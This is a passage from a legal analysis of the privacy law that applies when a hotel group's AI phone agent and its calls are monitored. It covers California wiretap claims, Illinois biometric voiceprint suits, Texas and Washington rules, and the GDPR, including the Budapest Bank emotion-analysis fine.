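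Doe pointed out that Meta automatically filtered out data it didn't want to store. Chhabria compared this to sorting mail, whereas reading requires "some effort at understanding the substantive meaning". Software that deletes card numbers from a hotel call before anyone stores the call would probably count as sorting. A language model that decides whether an AI agent gave dangerous advice would count as reading, because it has to interpret what both sides said.

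The timing argument could protect even a vendor that scores calls live. A guest's sentence reaches the hotel's agent almost instantly, while the vendor's software needs a moment to transcribe its copy. If 0.2 seconds was too late to count as in transit for Meta, a vendor could argue that it never reads a sentence in transit either. Chhabria admitted the outcome was strange, because Meta's conduct was effectively the same whether the data reached it just before or just after the clinic received it.

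Plaintiffs who sue over phone calls have good replies. Section 631 also covers messages that are being "received at any place within this state", and in Ribas the California Supreme Court refused to excuse a listener who argued that the call had already arrived. Ribas binds every court that applies CIPA, while Chhabria is a trial judge who reached his conclusion "without a great deal of confidence". He relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which judges read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. That rule matters less when a stranger listens to a phone call, which is what legislators meant to prohibit.

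Chhabria urged California's legislature to update CIPA and suggested it would be best "to erase the board entirely and start writing something new". Lawmakers left § 631 unchanged when they passed SB 690 the following year, so judges still have to decide how that section applies to software.

### Scoring calls live or overnight

The hotel group can choose when its vendor scores calls. If it sends finished transcripts the next morning, a guest will struggle to prove that the vendor read anything in transit. In Torres v. Prudential, a 2025 case about software that records what people enter into web forms, Judge Charles Breyer ruled for the defendants because nobody could read the data until the software had stored and reassembled it. Some of the software company's employees could open the finished replays, but Mayer Brown notes that this had no bearing on what happened in transit.

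Waiting until morning doesn't protect the hotel group under § 632, because the violation occurs when it records the call, even if nobody ever plays the recording. Chhabria rejected Doe's argument that Meta had violated § 631 by capturing her data to study later. He thought § 632 already covered intercepting and recording, so § 631 had to require something more.

The table shows how timing and notice interact in California when the vendor's only role is to score the calls.

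| When the vendor scores the call | Greeting mentions recording but not the vendor | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| Live | § 631 claim is plausible; § 632 claim is weaker | Both claims are plausible |
| Overnight, from the hotel group's recording | Both claims are weaker | § 632 claim is plausible; § 631 claim is weaker |

It also matters who makes the recording. Chhabria said Doe's argument about capturing data to study later was plausible, and another judge could accept it. A vendor that streams live audio to its own servers would then be exposed to liability under § 631 even if it didn't analyze the audio until midnight, but a vendor that receives a file from the hotel group would not, because it hasn't intercepted anything.

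Overnight scoring is less safe because it can only report a mistake afterward, while a live monitor might stop an agent from telling a stranger a guest's room number. The hotel group could run the most urgent checks inside the agent's own system, which has to process the call anyway, and send the rest to the scoring vendor the next day. Fewer companies would then hear the call live, but some legal risk would remain, because a judge may treat the agent's vendor as an outsider too, as Taylor v. ConverseNow shows.

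### Suing as a class

A federal judge can certify a class action for damages, in which one guest sues on behalf of thousands, only after finding that the questions common to everyone outweigh those that differ from person to person. In recent website-tracking cases, judges have certified some classes and refused to certify others.

In July 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to certify a class against Magnite, an advertising company that tracked browsers with a coded cookie. Magnite didn't know who was behind each code, and the people it tracked had used many websites with different privacy notices. The judge also relied on *Popa*, because the plaintiffs couldn't show a privacy injury for the whole class at once (Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026)). A judge in Northern California refused to certify a class against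 Capital One for similar reasons, according to Fenwick's *California Federal Court Denies Class Certification in CIPA Pixel-Tracking Case*.

Four days after the Magnite ruling, a California appeals court reversed a trial judge's refusal to certify a class of Adventist Health patients. The patients had logged in to a portal or submitted a health questionnaire, so Adventist knew who they were. They also had evidence that the tracking software behaved the same way each time, so one trial could settle whether it broke the law, as Kiefer and colleagues explain. A federal judge has also certified four classes of Facebook users who say Meta collected their health information (Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*).

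The hotel group's callers look more like Adventist's patients. Guests give their names when they book, and the same software processes every call. If the agent plays the same greeting to every caller, the judge can decide once whether that greeting covered the scoring vendor. The answer may vary from caller to caller if the group changed its greeting midyear, or if some callers reached the agent through a front desk that played no notice.

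Other differences would help the hotel group. Under § 632.7, the judge might have to find out what kind of phone was at each end of every call, at least if other courts follow Guerra. The effect of the confidentiality requirement is harder to predict. Under the Flanagan test, everyone who heard no notice could reasonably expect that nobody was recording, which favors certifying a class. But in the Otter case Judge Lee wanted to know what each plaintiff had talked about, and a judge who shares her view may not want to examine 10,000 bookings. A federal judge who follows the Magnite ruling could have the same difficulty in deciding standing.

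Time limits can also divide a class, because people have one year to bring a CIPA claim. A proposed class action can pause that deadline for the people it covers. In a suit over Meta's tracking on tax-filing websites, the plaintiffs first sued over financial information, then tried to include anyone whose data appeared in Meta's database. This counted against certification because the court would have had to work out who belonged to the original group, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

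A suit over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant involves facts closer to recorded calls. People who lived with an Alexa device someone else had registered sought damages under state wiretap laws. The judge refused to certify their class because they had no method for counting how often Amazon had recorded each of them without permission (MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025)). The same court later granted Amazon summary judgment on part of the case (*Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026)).

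The hotel group's callers would not have that problem, because its logs show the time and phone number of every call. These records help investigators, but plaintiffs can also use them to identify the class and count the violations. Deleting transcripts after 90 days reduces what a plaintiff can find, though the group must stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

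## Voiceprints and Illinois biometric privacy law

A hotel group can comply with every wiretap law and still violate the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) if its monitoring software measures callers' voices. A recording notice in the agent's greeting isn't enough, because BIPA requires written consent. The law covers voiceprints but not ordinary recordings, and courts haven't settled how to distinguish the two.

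### How software measures a voice

Diarization systems, which work out who spoke when, often start by cutting the audio into pieces a second or two long. The software measures how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. A neural network then reduces these measurements to a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, called a speaker embedding. Developers train the network on recordings of thousands of people until clips of the same person give similar lists and clips of different people don't, whatever the speakers are saying.

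To decide whether two clips come from the same person, the software usually calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the voices are.

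Suppose that an embedding had only three numbers, and that three clips from one hotel call gave these:

- Clip A: (3, 4, 0)
- Clip B: (4, 3, 0)
- Clip C: (0, 3, 4)

Each list has a length of 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. Comparing clip A with the other two gives:

A and B: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96

A and C: (3 × 0 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48

If the developer set the threshold at 0.7, the software would attribute A and B to one speaker and C to another, perhaps the guest's husband. At a lower threshold it might treat the couple as one speaker, and at a higher one it might treat the guest as two speakers when she moves away from the phone.

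### Separating, recognizing and naming speakers

To separate the speakers in one call, the software only has to compare clips from that call. It labels the speakers "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" and can delete the embeddings once the transcript is finished.

To recognize a speaker across calls, a company has to keep her voice embedding and compare it with those of later callers. The hotel group could then learn that the woman who phoned on Tuesday also phoned in March, without knowing who she is. To name her, it would need other information, such as the reservation she made in March. A company can also name speakers without measuring their voices, since guests give their names when they book and people often log in to online meetings.

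The same embedding can serve all of these purposes. The important differences are how long the company keeps it and what the company compares it with, which callers cannot see.

Recognizing one person by voice can also involve measuring other people's voices. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) explains that customers enroll in the Voice ID feature of Amazon's Alexa assistant by reading several phrases aloud. Julia Bloom Stebbins never enrolled, but she spoke near a device belonging to Jason Stebbins, who had. She alleged that Alexa took her voiceprint to check whether it matched his, and a federal court let the suit proceed, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed*. A hotel that recognized returning guests by voice would likewise have to measure the voices of callers who had never agreed to it.

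### What BIPA requires

BIPA lists voiceprints as "biometric identifiers", along with fingerprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, but it doesn't define "voiceprint". It also protects "biometric information", which means information based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual". Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California discusses both definitions in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), an early ruling in Delgado v. Meta.

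A private company that collects or holds this data has five main duties:

- It must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it is satisfied, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.
- Before collecting the data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release.
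- It may not disclose the data without the person's consent, unless the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person requested or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
- It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data.
- It must protect the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as its other sensitive information.

The hotel group's 90-day limit on transcripts is well within the three-year limit, but 90 days may be too long to keep embeddings. If a vendor makes embeddings only to separate speakers, their purpose ends when the transcript is done.

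The written release is the hardest requirement to meet on a phone call. Since August 2024, BIPA has allowed electronic signatures, defined to include an electronic sound, so a caller's recorded "yes" might count. But the notice must still be in writing. The hotel group would probably have to text it to the caller before the software measured her voice, and few people booking a room would want to wait. Releases are easier to get from receptionists, because BIPA lets an employer make signing one a condition of employment.

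The ban on profiting from biometric data is narrower than it sounds. Illston dismissed Natalie Delgado's claim under it because Delgado alleged mainly that Meta had used voice data to improve its technology. In the cases that had succeeded, the defendants had given someone access to biometric data, or to a product that incorporated it, in return for something of value. A scoring vendor that uses hotel calls to improve its software is therefore safer under this provision than under § 631 of California's wiretap law, where product improvement is some of the plaintiffs' best evidence. The vendor would still need a release that covers this use.

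### Exemptions and companies outside Illinois

BIPA does not apply to financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, or to their affiliates. A bank that monitors its own AI agent is therefore exempt. The exemption does not explicitly cover suppliers, so a company that analyzes calls for a bank would have to persuade a court that it is exempt too.

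The definition of a biometric identifier also excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, and information collected, used or stored for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital (2023), a case about fingerprint scanners on medicine cabinets, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the HIPAA exclusion can cover information from health workers as well as patients. A clinic whose AI agent books appointments has a reasonable argument for the exemption, though it is less clear that a patient calling from home is in a health care setting.

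BIPA exempts government agencies and contractors working for them. It has no exemption for quality control or safety, so the hotel group would have to comply even if it measured voices only to find out which of two people its agent had misled.

The law's reach outside Illinois is harder to predict. Illinois statutes generally apply only within the state unless lawmakers clearly intend otherwise, so courts ask whether the relevant events happened "primarily and substantially" there. In 2021 a federal court in Delaware dismissed the first version of the suit over Amazon's processing of calls to John Hancock, because the callers' presence in Illinois was not enough to connect the case to the state. In Patel v. Facebook (2019), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit thought Illinois lawmakers had probably meant to protect people in the state even when some of the processing happened elsewhere.

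If the hotel group's agent runs on a server in Virginia, the vendor can cite the Delaware ruling. But a guest who calls from Chicago to book a room there has a stronger counterargument than John Hancock's customers had, because the hotel is also in Illinois.

A contract that chooses another state's law is unlikely to help a company avoid BIPA, and most people who phone a hotel haven't agreed to one. Meta's terms specify California law, but Illston applied BIPA to Delgado's claims. She reasoned that California's consumer privacy law doesn't protect people in Illinois and lets individuals sue only after a security breach. In February 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the federal court in Southern Illinois reached the same result in another suit over Messenger (Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026)).

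### Must a voiceprint identify someone?

Companies sued under BIPA often argue that they never identified anyone by voice. The term "biometric identifier" gives this argument some support, but the words "used to identify an individual" appear only in the definition of biometric information, not in the list that includes voiceprints.

Several judges in Northern Illinois have concluded that a voiceprint is data that could identify someone, whether or not a company uses it that way. One of these rulings, Carpenter v. McDonald's (2022), concerned a voice assistant that takes customers' orders. The judge relied partly on a patent for the technology and thought it reasonable to infer that the assistant measured customers' voices, though this was "far from proven".

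The Ninth Circuit considered a similar question about faces in Zellmer v. Meta (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook suggested names for people in photos by turning each face into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and comparing it with stored templates of users' faces. The court agreed with Zellmer that BIPA protects people who have never used a company's product, which matters for anyone monitoring an agent's conversations with outsiders. Zellmer lost because the evidence showed that the face signatures could not identify anyone. Facebook discarded them almost immediately and had no template of Zellmer's face to compare them with.

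Both sides can cite this decision. Meta won, but the court approved an Illinois ruling that, even if a company doesn't use face scans to identify people, "BIPA applies if it could."

### Delgado v. Meta

Delgado, who lives in Illinois, dictated messages, sent voice recordings and made audio calls on Messenger. She sued Meta in August 2023, alleging that it had made a voiceprint of her without a written release. She relied partly on a Meta patent that describes identifying people by voice. In one example, a device at Marsha's house recognizes the voice of her visitor Jan, who is watching television, and selects content and advertisements for the two of them. Delgado also quoted a Meta privacy notice that listed "voice recordings which may be used to identify you" among the data Meta may collect.

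Illston thought these allegations sufficient at the pleading stage, although owning a patent doesn't prove that a company uses the invention. The parties then disputed what evidence Meta had to hand over. Meta wanted to limit its answers to technology it had "set up" to analyze the voices of Illinois users. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (2025), Meta argued that BIPA does not cover technology that could turn a recording into other data that could then identify someone. Illston ordered Meta to answer anyway and left the legal question for later.

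Illston denied Meta's motion for summary judgment in May 2026, in a decision sealed until June (MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026)). Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and systems that estimate probable matches. Illston held that a jury should decide whether Meta could identify Delgado. Barnes & Thornburg report that she also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrollment, like Alexa's, and declined to "precisely delineate" when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

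Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately. It framed the issue as whether recordings are biometric simply because a company could, but does not, turn them into data that might identify people, according to MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026). The objection is serious because anyone can download software that makes speaker embeddings from ordinary audio. If that ability were enough, almost every company with a recording of a phone call would hold a voiceprint. The legislature chose the word "voiceprint," which is narrower than "recording."

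Delgado's lawyers argued that the case doesn't depend on that question, because the parties also dispute what kind of voice data Meta actually processed and stored, which is a matter for the jury (MLex's *Meta shouldn't get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints, plaintiffs say* (2026)). Meta's hypothetical about bare recordings won't matter if the jury finds that Meta built models of individual voices, but Delgado will find the objection much harder to avoid if the jury finds that Meta held only recordings.

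On July 23, 2026, Illston refused Meta permission to appeal. She thought Meta was straining to present a purely legal question when the Zellmer decision had already set the legal standard (MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026)). Meta will normally have to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. In August, Delgado asked Illston to certify a class of Illinois residents who had posted Facebook videos containing their voices or sent unencrypted audio or video messages on Messenger (MLex's *Plaintiff seeks class certification in US case against Meta over voiceprints* (2026)).

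The capability test under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is whether a vendor could use a conversation for its own purposes, while the test under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is whether a company could use voice data to identify someone. A vendor that trains a language model on anonymous transcripts might fail the CIPA test but pass the BIPA test, because it uses the transcripts for its own purposes but has no voiceprints.

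The table gives the likely strength of an Illinois guest's BIPA claim if she has signed nothing. These are predictions, since none of the rulings above concerns safety monitoring.

| What the vendor does | Guest's BIPA claim |
|---|---|
| Records and transcribes calls without measuring voices | Weak, unless courts read Delgado very broadly |
| Makes embeddings to separate speakers and deletes them after each call | Uncertain |
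| Keeps embeddings and compares them with later calls | Strong |
| Keeps embeddings linked to guests' names | Very strong |

The case most relevant to oversight is uncertain. A vendor that deletes its embeddings can argue that they are like Facebook's short-lived face signatures. But Facebook did not know who Zellmer was, while the hotel group knows the guest's name from her booking. The guest could argue that the embedding was capable of identifying her for as long as the vendor kept it with her reservation. Deleting the embedding quickly and never storing it with the booking would weaken that argument.

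### Suits over meeting assistants

Plaintiffs in most of the newer suits treat diarization itself as voiceprinting. Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies.AI, which makes a meeting assistant, in federal court in Central Illinois on December 18, 2025. Fireflies had recorded her at a nonprofit group's meeting, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*. She alleges that Fireflies collected her biometric data without giving her written notice or a chance to consent, and that it published no adequate policy on retaining and destroying such data. Fireflies had not yet started defending the case when Fisher Phillips' *AI Meeting Tools Are the Latest Target of Illinois BIPA Class Actions* appeared in early 2026. By March, Ethan Fricker had filed a similar suit, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

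The voiceprint claim against Otter.ai has gone further. Jasper and Michael Walker sued in August 2025, alleging that Otter's software captured "speaker identification data" from Zoom meetings (MLex, *Otter.ai faces US biometric privacy lawsuit over Zoom voiceprint collection*, 2025). They proposed a class covering the previous five years (Bloomberg Law, *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection*, 2025), whereas CIPA plaintiffs have only one year to sue. Judge Eumi Lee let the claim continue in August 2026, but Otter can still try to prove that its software doesn't make voiceprints.

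On February 5, 2026, five Illinois residents sued Microsoft in Washington State on the same theory, alleging that live transcription in Teams works out who said what by assessing pitch, tone and timbre (Top Class Actions (2026)).

The suit over Zoom's AI Companion includes more technical evidence than the others. Ken Sheldon and Shanaya Grant filed it in Northern California on September 25, 2026. They allege that the tool tells speakers apart by comparing numeric profiles of their voices, and that guests without Zoom accounts saw only a pop-up saying that AI Companion was on. *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) describes a test the plaintiffs ran. They recorded a meeting and gave the audio to Scribe, a Zoom product for developers, along with short, unlabeled voice samples recorded separately. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the right person's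 speech throughout the meeting.

If this account is accurate, the software can recognize a voice from a different recording as well as separate the speakers within one. That is better evidence of capability than a patent. But the plaintiffs supplied the samples, so the test doesn't show that Zoom keeps profiles from one meeting to the next. Applying the result to Zoom's AI features also depends on Zoom's reported statement that they use the same technology as Scribe. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the claims.

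The plaintiffs object that Zoom left it to meeting hosts to obtain consent. The same objection could apply to a vendor that supplies the hotel group's agent, because BIPA's consent rule applies to any private company that collects the data. Passing voiceprints to the scoring vendor would be a disclosure, which also requires consent.

### Suits over phone calls

Plaintiffs have brought similar claims over AI phone agents. In March 2024 a customer sued Domino's and ConverseNow, the agent vendor that Taylor later sued in California over wiretapping. At least 57 Illinois stores used the agent, according to the complaint as reported in *Domino's Illegally Captures Illinois Customers' Voiceprints During Calls, Class Action Says*, a ClassAction.org article.

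Two Illinois customers, Carol Krupke and Jeanne Thomas, have accused Walmart of making voiceprints from service calls (TechRepublic, *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls*, 2026). Another customer, Amber Smith, alleges that Walmart's AI phone system captured her voiceprint on two calls in December 2025 and one in July 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1622*).

These plaintiffs will have to prove that the software measured voices, since an agent can transcribe speech without identifying the speaker. Even Loevy, a law firm that represents plaintiffs against AI companies, accepts in *BIPA AI* that some tools transcribe speech without creating a biometric identifier.

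Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meta extracted voiceprints to train audio models on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. It argues that Meta should have identified the speakers and obtained a release from each. A company with no interest in who was speaking would then have to collect more personal information to comply with a privacy law. The hotel group's scoring vendor could avoid this problem by training on text.

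### Damages after Clay v. Union Pacific

A successful BIPA plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if they are greater. For a while, the main question was how to count violations. In Cothron v. White Castle (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company commits a new violation every time it scans the same person without consent. White Castle, whose employees used their fingerprints to access computers, estimated it could owe more than $17 billion. The court said judges could award less and invited the legislature to clarify the law.

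In August 2024, Illinois lawmakers amended the state's biometric privacy law so that if a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method, that person can recover only once for the collection. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied this limit to suits already pending when the amendment passed. It did so in Clay v. Union Pacific, decided on April 1, 2026, where it treated the amendment as a change to the remedy, not to companies' duties. State courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law, but any disagreement would affect only violations that predate the amendment.

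Suppose 5,000 people in Illinois each phone the hotel group four times, and the agent vendor makes a voiceprint on each of the 20,000 calls without a release.

| Type of violation | Once per person | Once per call |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent ($1,000) | $5 million | $20 million |
| Intentional or reckless ($5,000) | $25 million | $100 million |

The first column shows the current rule. Amber Smith, for example, could recover a single award of $1,000 or $5,000 from Walmart for collecting her voiceprint, even though she alleges three calls. By contrast, a California guest's damages under CIPA can increase with each call.

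The total could still exceed the amounts in the first column. The amendment treats disclosure separately from collection and counts each recipient, so a guest could seek a second recovery if the agent vendor also sent her voiceprint to the scoring vendor. At $1,000 per recovery, that would raise the total for negligent violations from $5 million to $10 million. She could also sue more than one company, and might be able to recover again if a company collected her voiceprint by a new method.

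Large classes can still be expensive under a per-person limit. According to Duane Morris, a federal judge in Illinois certified a class of 1.2 million Alexa users in Gundersen v. Amazon, a case over Voice ID. At $1,000 each, they could claim $1.2 billion.

### Texas and Washington

Texas also requires a company to inform people and obtain consent before it captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be written, so a spoken notice and a clear "yes" could be enough. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over facial recognition, and Google paid $1.375 billion to resolve claims that included voiceprints, according to Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026).

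Since January 2026, Texas has exempted biometric data that companies process while developing, training or evaluating AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A vendor that separates speakers to evaluate an AI agent has a good argument that the exemption covers its work, but BIPA has no equivalent.

Washington has two relevant laws. Its 2017 biometric identifier law excludes audio recordings and data generated from them, which seems to leave out most call monitoring, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The stricter My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects voice recordings from which someone could extract an identifying template, if the data identify a person alone or combined with other data, and it lets individuals sue under the state's consumer protection law. The act counts biometric data as health data, so a hotel that records a guest in Seattle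 may have to comply even if she never mentions her health.

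## European data protection law and monitored conversations

A business faces little risk under US wiretap law if it has everyone's consent and stays within what they agreed to. Under the European Union's GDPR, however, the hotel group needs a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses a German caller's words, and consent is only one of six possible grounds. Even with a valid ground, the group must limit the data it collects, tell the caller about the collection and delete the data on time.

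The GDPR covers businesses established in the EU and businesses elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. A single hotel in Chicago probably isn't covered just because someone calls it from Munich, but a hotel group with a German website and prices in euros is, wherever its servers are. The group's recordings, transcripts and scores are personal data because they relate to an identifiable guest. They remain personal data after her name is deleted if a phone number or reservation still identifies her.

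Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a hotel group with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €40 million. The guest can also sue, but she has to show actual harm, though distress can count. She can't claim a fixed sum like California's $5,000 per violation.

### Controllers and processors

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hotel group decided to put an AI agent on its phone line and to monitor it, so the group is the controller. Its agent vendor is normally a processor. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, reaches the same conclusion about hired agents in general in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The AEPD also expects the controller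 to map where the data goes and work out the role of every company that handles it, which for the hotel group includes the transcription supplier and the model provider.

A processor needs a contract that limits it to the controller's documented instructions. If the scoring vendor trains its own models on the calls, it is pursuing its own purpose, and the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use. This rule resembles California's extension test more than the capability test, because a vendor that could train on the calls but never does remains a processor.

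If the vendor trains on the calls, it needs its own legal ground, and the hotel group has to justify handing them over for a purpose unrelated to the guest's booking. The AEPD accepts that such reuse can be lawful but expects the controller to keep it under control. It gives security and the retraining of language models as examples of purposes that may be unrelated to the controller's. A vendor that pools safety incidents from all its clients would therefore probably become a controller too.

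A supplier isn't necessarily a processor just because a contract or privacy notice calls it one. The Hungarian railway MÁV uses an AI phone agent to answer questions about timetables and fares, and its privacy notice describes one supplier as a processor that analyzes errors, fixes them and develops the system. That description is accurate if the supplier only improves MÁV's agent, but it would be wrong if the supplier used passengers' calls to build a product for other customers.

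### Choosing a legal ground

A hotel group can process what a guest says about dates and payment because it needs this information to perform a contract with her. It can't rely on the same legal ground for monitoring, since it could book her a room without scoring the call.

Relying on consent instead would leave gaps where oversight matters most. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A hotel's AI agent could ask guests for consent and take the booking whatever they answer, but a caller who plans to trick the agent into revealing another guest's room number will refuse.

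A legal obligation would avoid this problem, but it must come from EU law or the law of a member state. A promise to an insurer or an order from a US court would not qualify. European requirements to keep AI logs may create such an obligation for some systems.

That leaves legitimate interests, which allow processing without consent if it is necessary and people's rights don't outweigh the interest behind it. The AEPD thinks this ground covers the extra cybersecurity work that AI agents require, provided the work is necessary and proportionate. Checking whether a caller manipulated an agent is close to cybersecurity, but checking whether the agent quoted the wrong price is ordinary quality control, which the hotel group has to justify without relying on the AEPD's view.

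### Legitimate interests in three steps

The hotel group must first state its purpose precisely. Checking whether the agent invents bookings, gives dangerous advice or reveals guests' details would be precise enough. "Improving our services" is too vague and could cover several purposes that each need a separate assessment.

Next, the group must show that monitoring is necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would work about as well. A regulator might suggest scoring a sample of the calls. Suppose that the agent reveals a guest's room number in one call out of 5,000, and that the group takes 10,000 calls a month. In a month with two such calls, a random 5% sample would miss each with a probability of 0.95, so the chance of catching at least one is:

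1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or just under 10%

The group therefore has a good case for scoring every call, at least to detect rare and serious failures, but a much weaker case for giving the vendor audio when text would do, or for letting the vendor keep transcripts after scoring. If the only concern is wrong prices, comparing the booking system's records with a short extract of the call may be enough.

Finally, the group must weigh its interest against the guest's. Monitoring also benefits other guests, which counts in the group's favor. But almost everyone in the recordings did nothing wrong, and a caller booking a room may not expect another company to read the transcript. A clear greeting, quick deletion and a working way to object would help the group. With these safeguards, the group should pass this balancing test if it judges only the agent, although no European court or regulator appears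 to have decided a case about monitoring an AI agent for safety.

Training the vendor's own models is harder to justify. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expects most developers of AI systems to rely on legitimate interests, which they can do only if they meet the conditions and adopt sufficient safeguards. A guest who phoned a hotel has no relationship with the scoring vendor and gains little from its next product. The table gives the likely results for different purposes.

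| Purpose | Vendor's role | Can it rest on legitimate interests? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the agent's answers for errors and unsafe behavior | Processor | Probably, with notice and short retention |
| Pool serious incidents from all clients | Controller for the pooling | Arguable, and easier if the hotel group first removes callers' words and identities |
| Train the vendor's own models | Controller for the training | Doubtful unless callers know about it and can easily object |
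| Rank guests by how angry they sound | Processor | Probably not, as Budapest Bank found |

### The Budapest Bank decision

Budapest Bank recorded every call to its customer service line. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords, estimated the customers' emotions, and ranked the customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the audio for 45 days, according to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reproduces the Hungarian regulator's summary. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports that the bank also used the results to rate its staff's work.

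The regulator, NAIH, noticed the analysis while dealing with another matter and opened an investigation in 2021. The investigation covered the period from May 2018, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The bank's privacy notice contained nothing substantive about voice analysis and gave only quality assurance and complaint prevention as reasons for recording.

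The bank relied on its legitimate interests in keeping customers and working more efficiently. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026) explains that the bank never separated the processing for each interest, either in the notice or in its balancing test. In its impact assessment, the bank concluded that the analysis was high-risk but proposed no real solution. Customers nominally had a right to object, but the bank had no technical means of honoring an objection and knew this when it planned the system. NAIH decided that the bank could not rely on legitimate interests or on any other ground.

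On February 8, 2022, NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analyzing emotions and bring the rest of the processing into line with the GDPR. Lewis Silkin describes the fine as a penalty for automated decision-making and profiling, but the EDPB summary doesn't list Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, among the breaches, possibly because employees chose whom to call.

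Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, doubted that the software could detect emotions accurately and thought companies could justify such analysis only in rare cases, such as some treatment of patients, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022). NAIH did not object to AI as such.

The hotel group's system is much like the bank's, since software analyzes every recorded call and staff follow up on some. Scoring the calls overnight helps the group under § 631 of California's wiretap law but not here, because the bank also scored its calls overnight. The group's best argument is that it judges the agent, not the guest. That argument is weaker if the vendor's questions include whether the guest sounded upset, which a deployer might innocently add as a sign that the call went badly.

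### Decisions since 2022

A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), and the fine remains Hungary's highest under the GDPR. No later European decision on AI call analysis appears to be as detailed. But CMS reports that NAIH reviewed banks' use of AI in 2025, including the sources of training data and the accuracy of models, and that most of its decisions aren't public.

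Hungary's data protection authority fined a railway company 50 million forints, roughly €130,000, over security cameras that recorded sound at suburban stations around Budapest (NAIH, 2025). By the end of 2023, cameras were recording sound at 19 stations, which an average of more than 34,000 passengers passed through each working day. The operator had not looked for cameras with microphones, but if a camera had one, the operator left it on.

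The company told NAIH that recording sound helped to protect staff and to check security guards' conduct when someone disputed it. NAIH found that the company had no valid legal ground for recording sound and had done no impact assessment, and that the notice at the stations mentioned sound only in tiny print. In future, the company may record sound only where a documented assessment shows that it can't achieve its aims without sound. A deployer that leaves call recording on because its agent platform turned it on by default could face the same criticism.

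### Notice, access and objection

The hotel group has to tell callers who it is, why it records, which legal ground it relies on, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights callers have. If it relies on legitimate interests, it must name those interests. To keep the greeting short, the hotel group can give the essentials there and offer the rest by text message or on a website. The essentials should include the AI analysis and any use callers would not expect, such as training. The AEPD expects a controller to tell people if an agent sends their data to another company's generative AI service.

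The group also has duties toward people who never call, such as a colleague whose e-mail an agent reads. Under the GDPR, it normally has to inform them within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

A guest can ask for a copy of her data and should normally receive it within a month. The copy would usually include the recording, the transcript and any assessment that relates to her. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by France's Council for AI and Digital Technology (CIANum) and the CNIL, warns that people may not know which agent collected their data, where it went or whom to ask. The hotel group can avoid some of this confusion by keeping one transcript that its staff can find by phone number or reservation. Before sending a copy, the group may have to remove details about other people, such as a second guest on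 the call.

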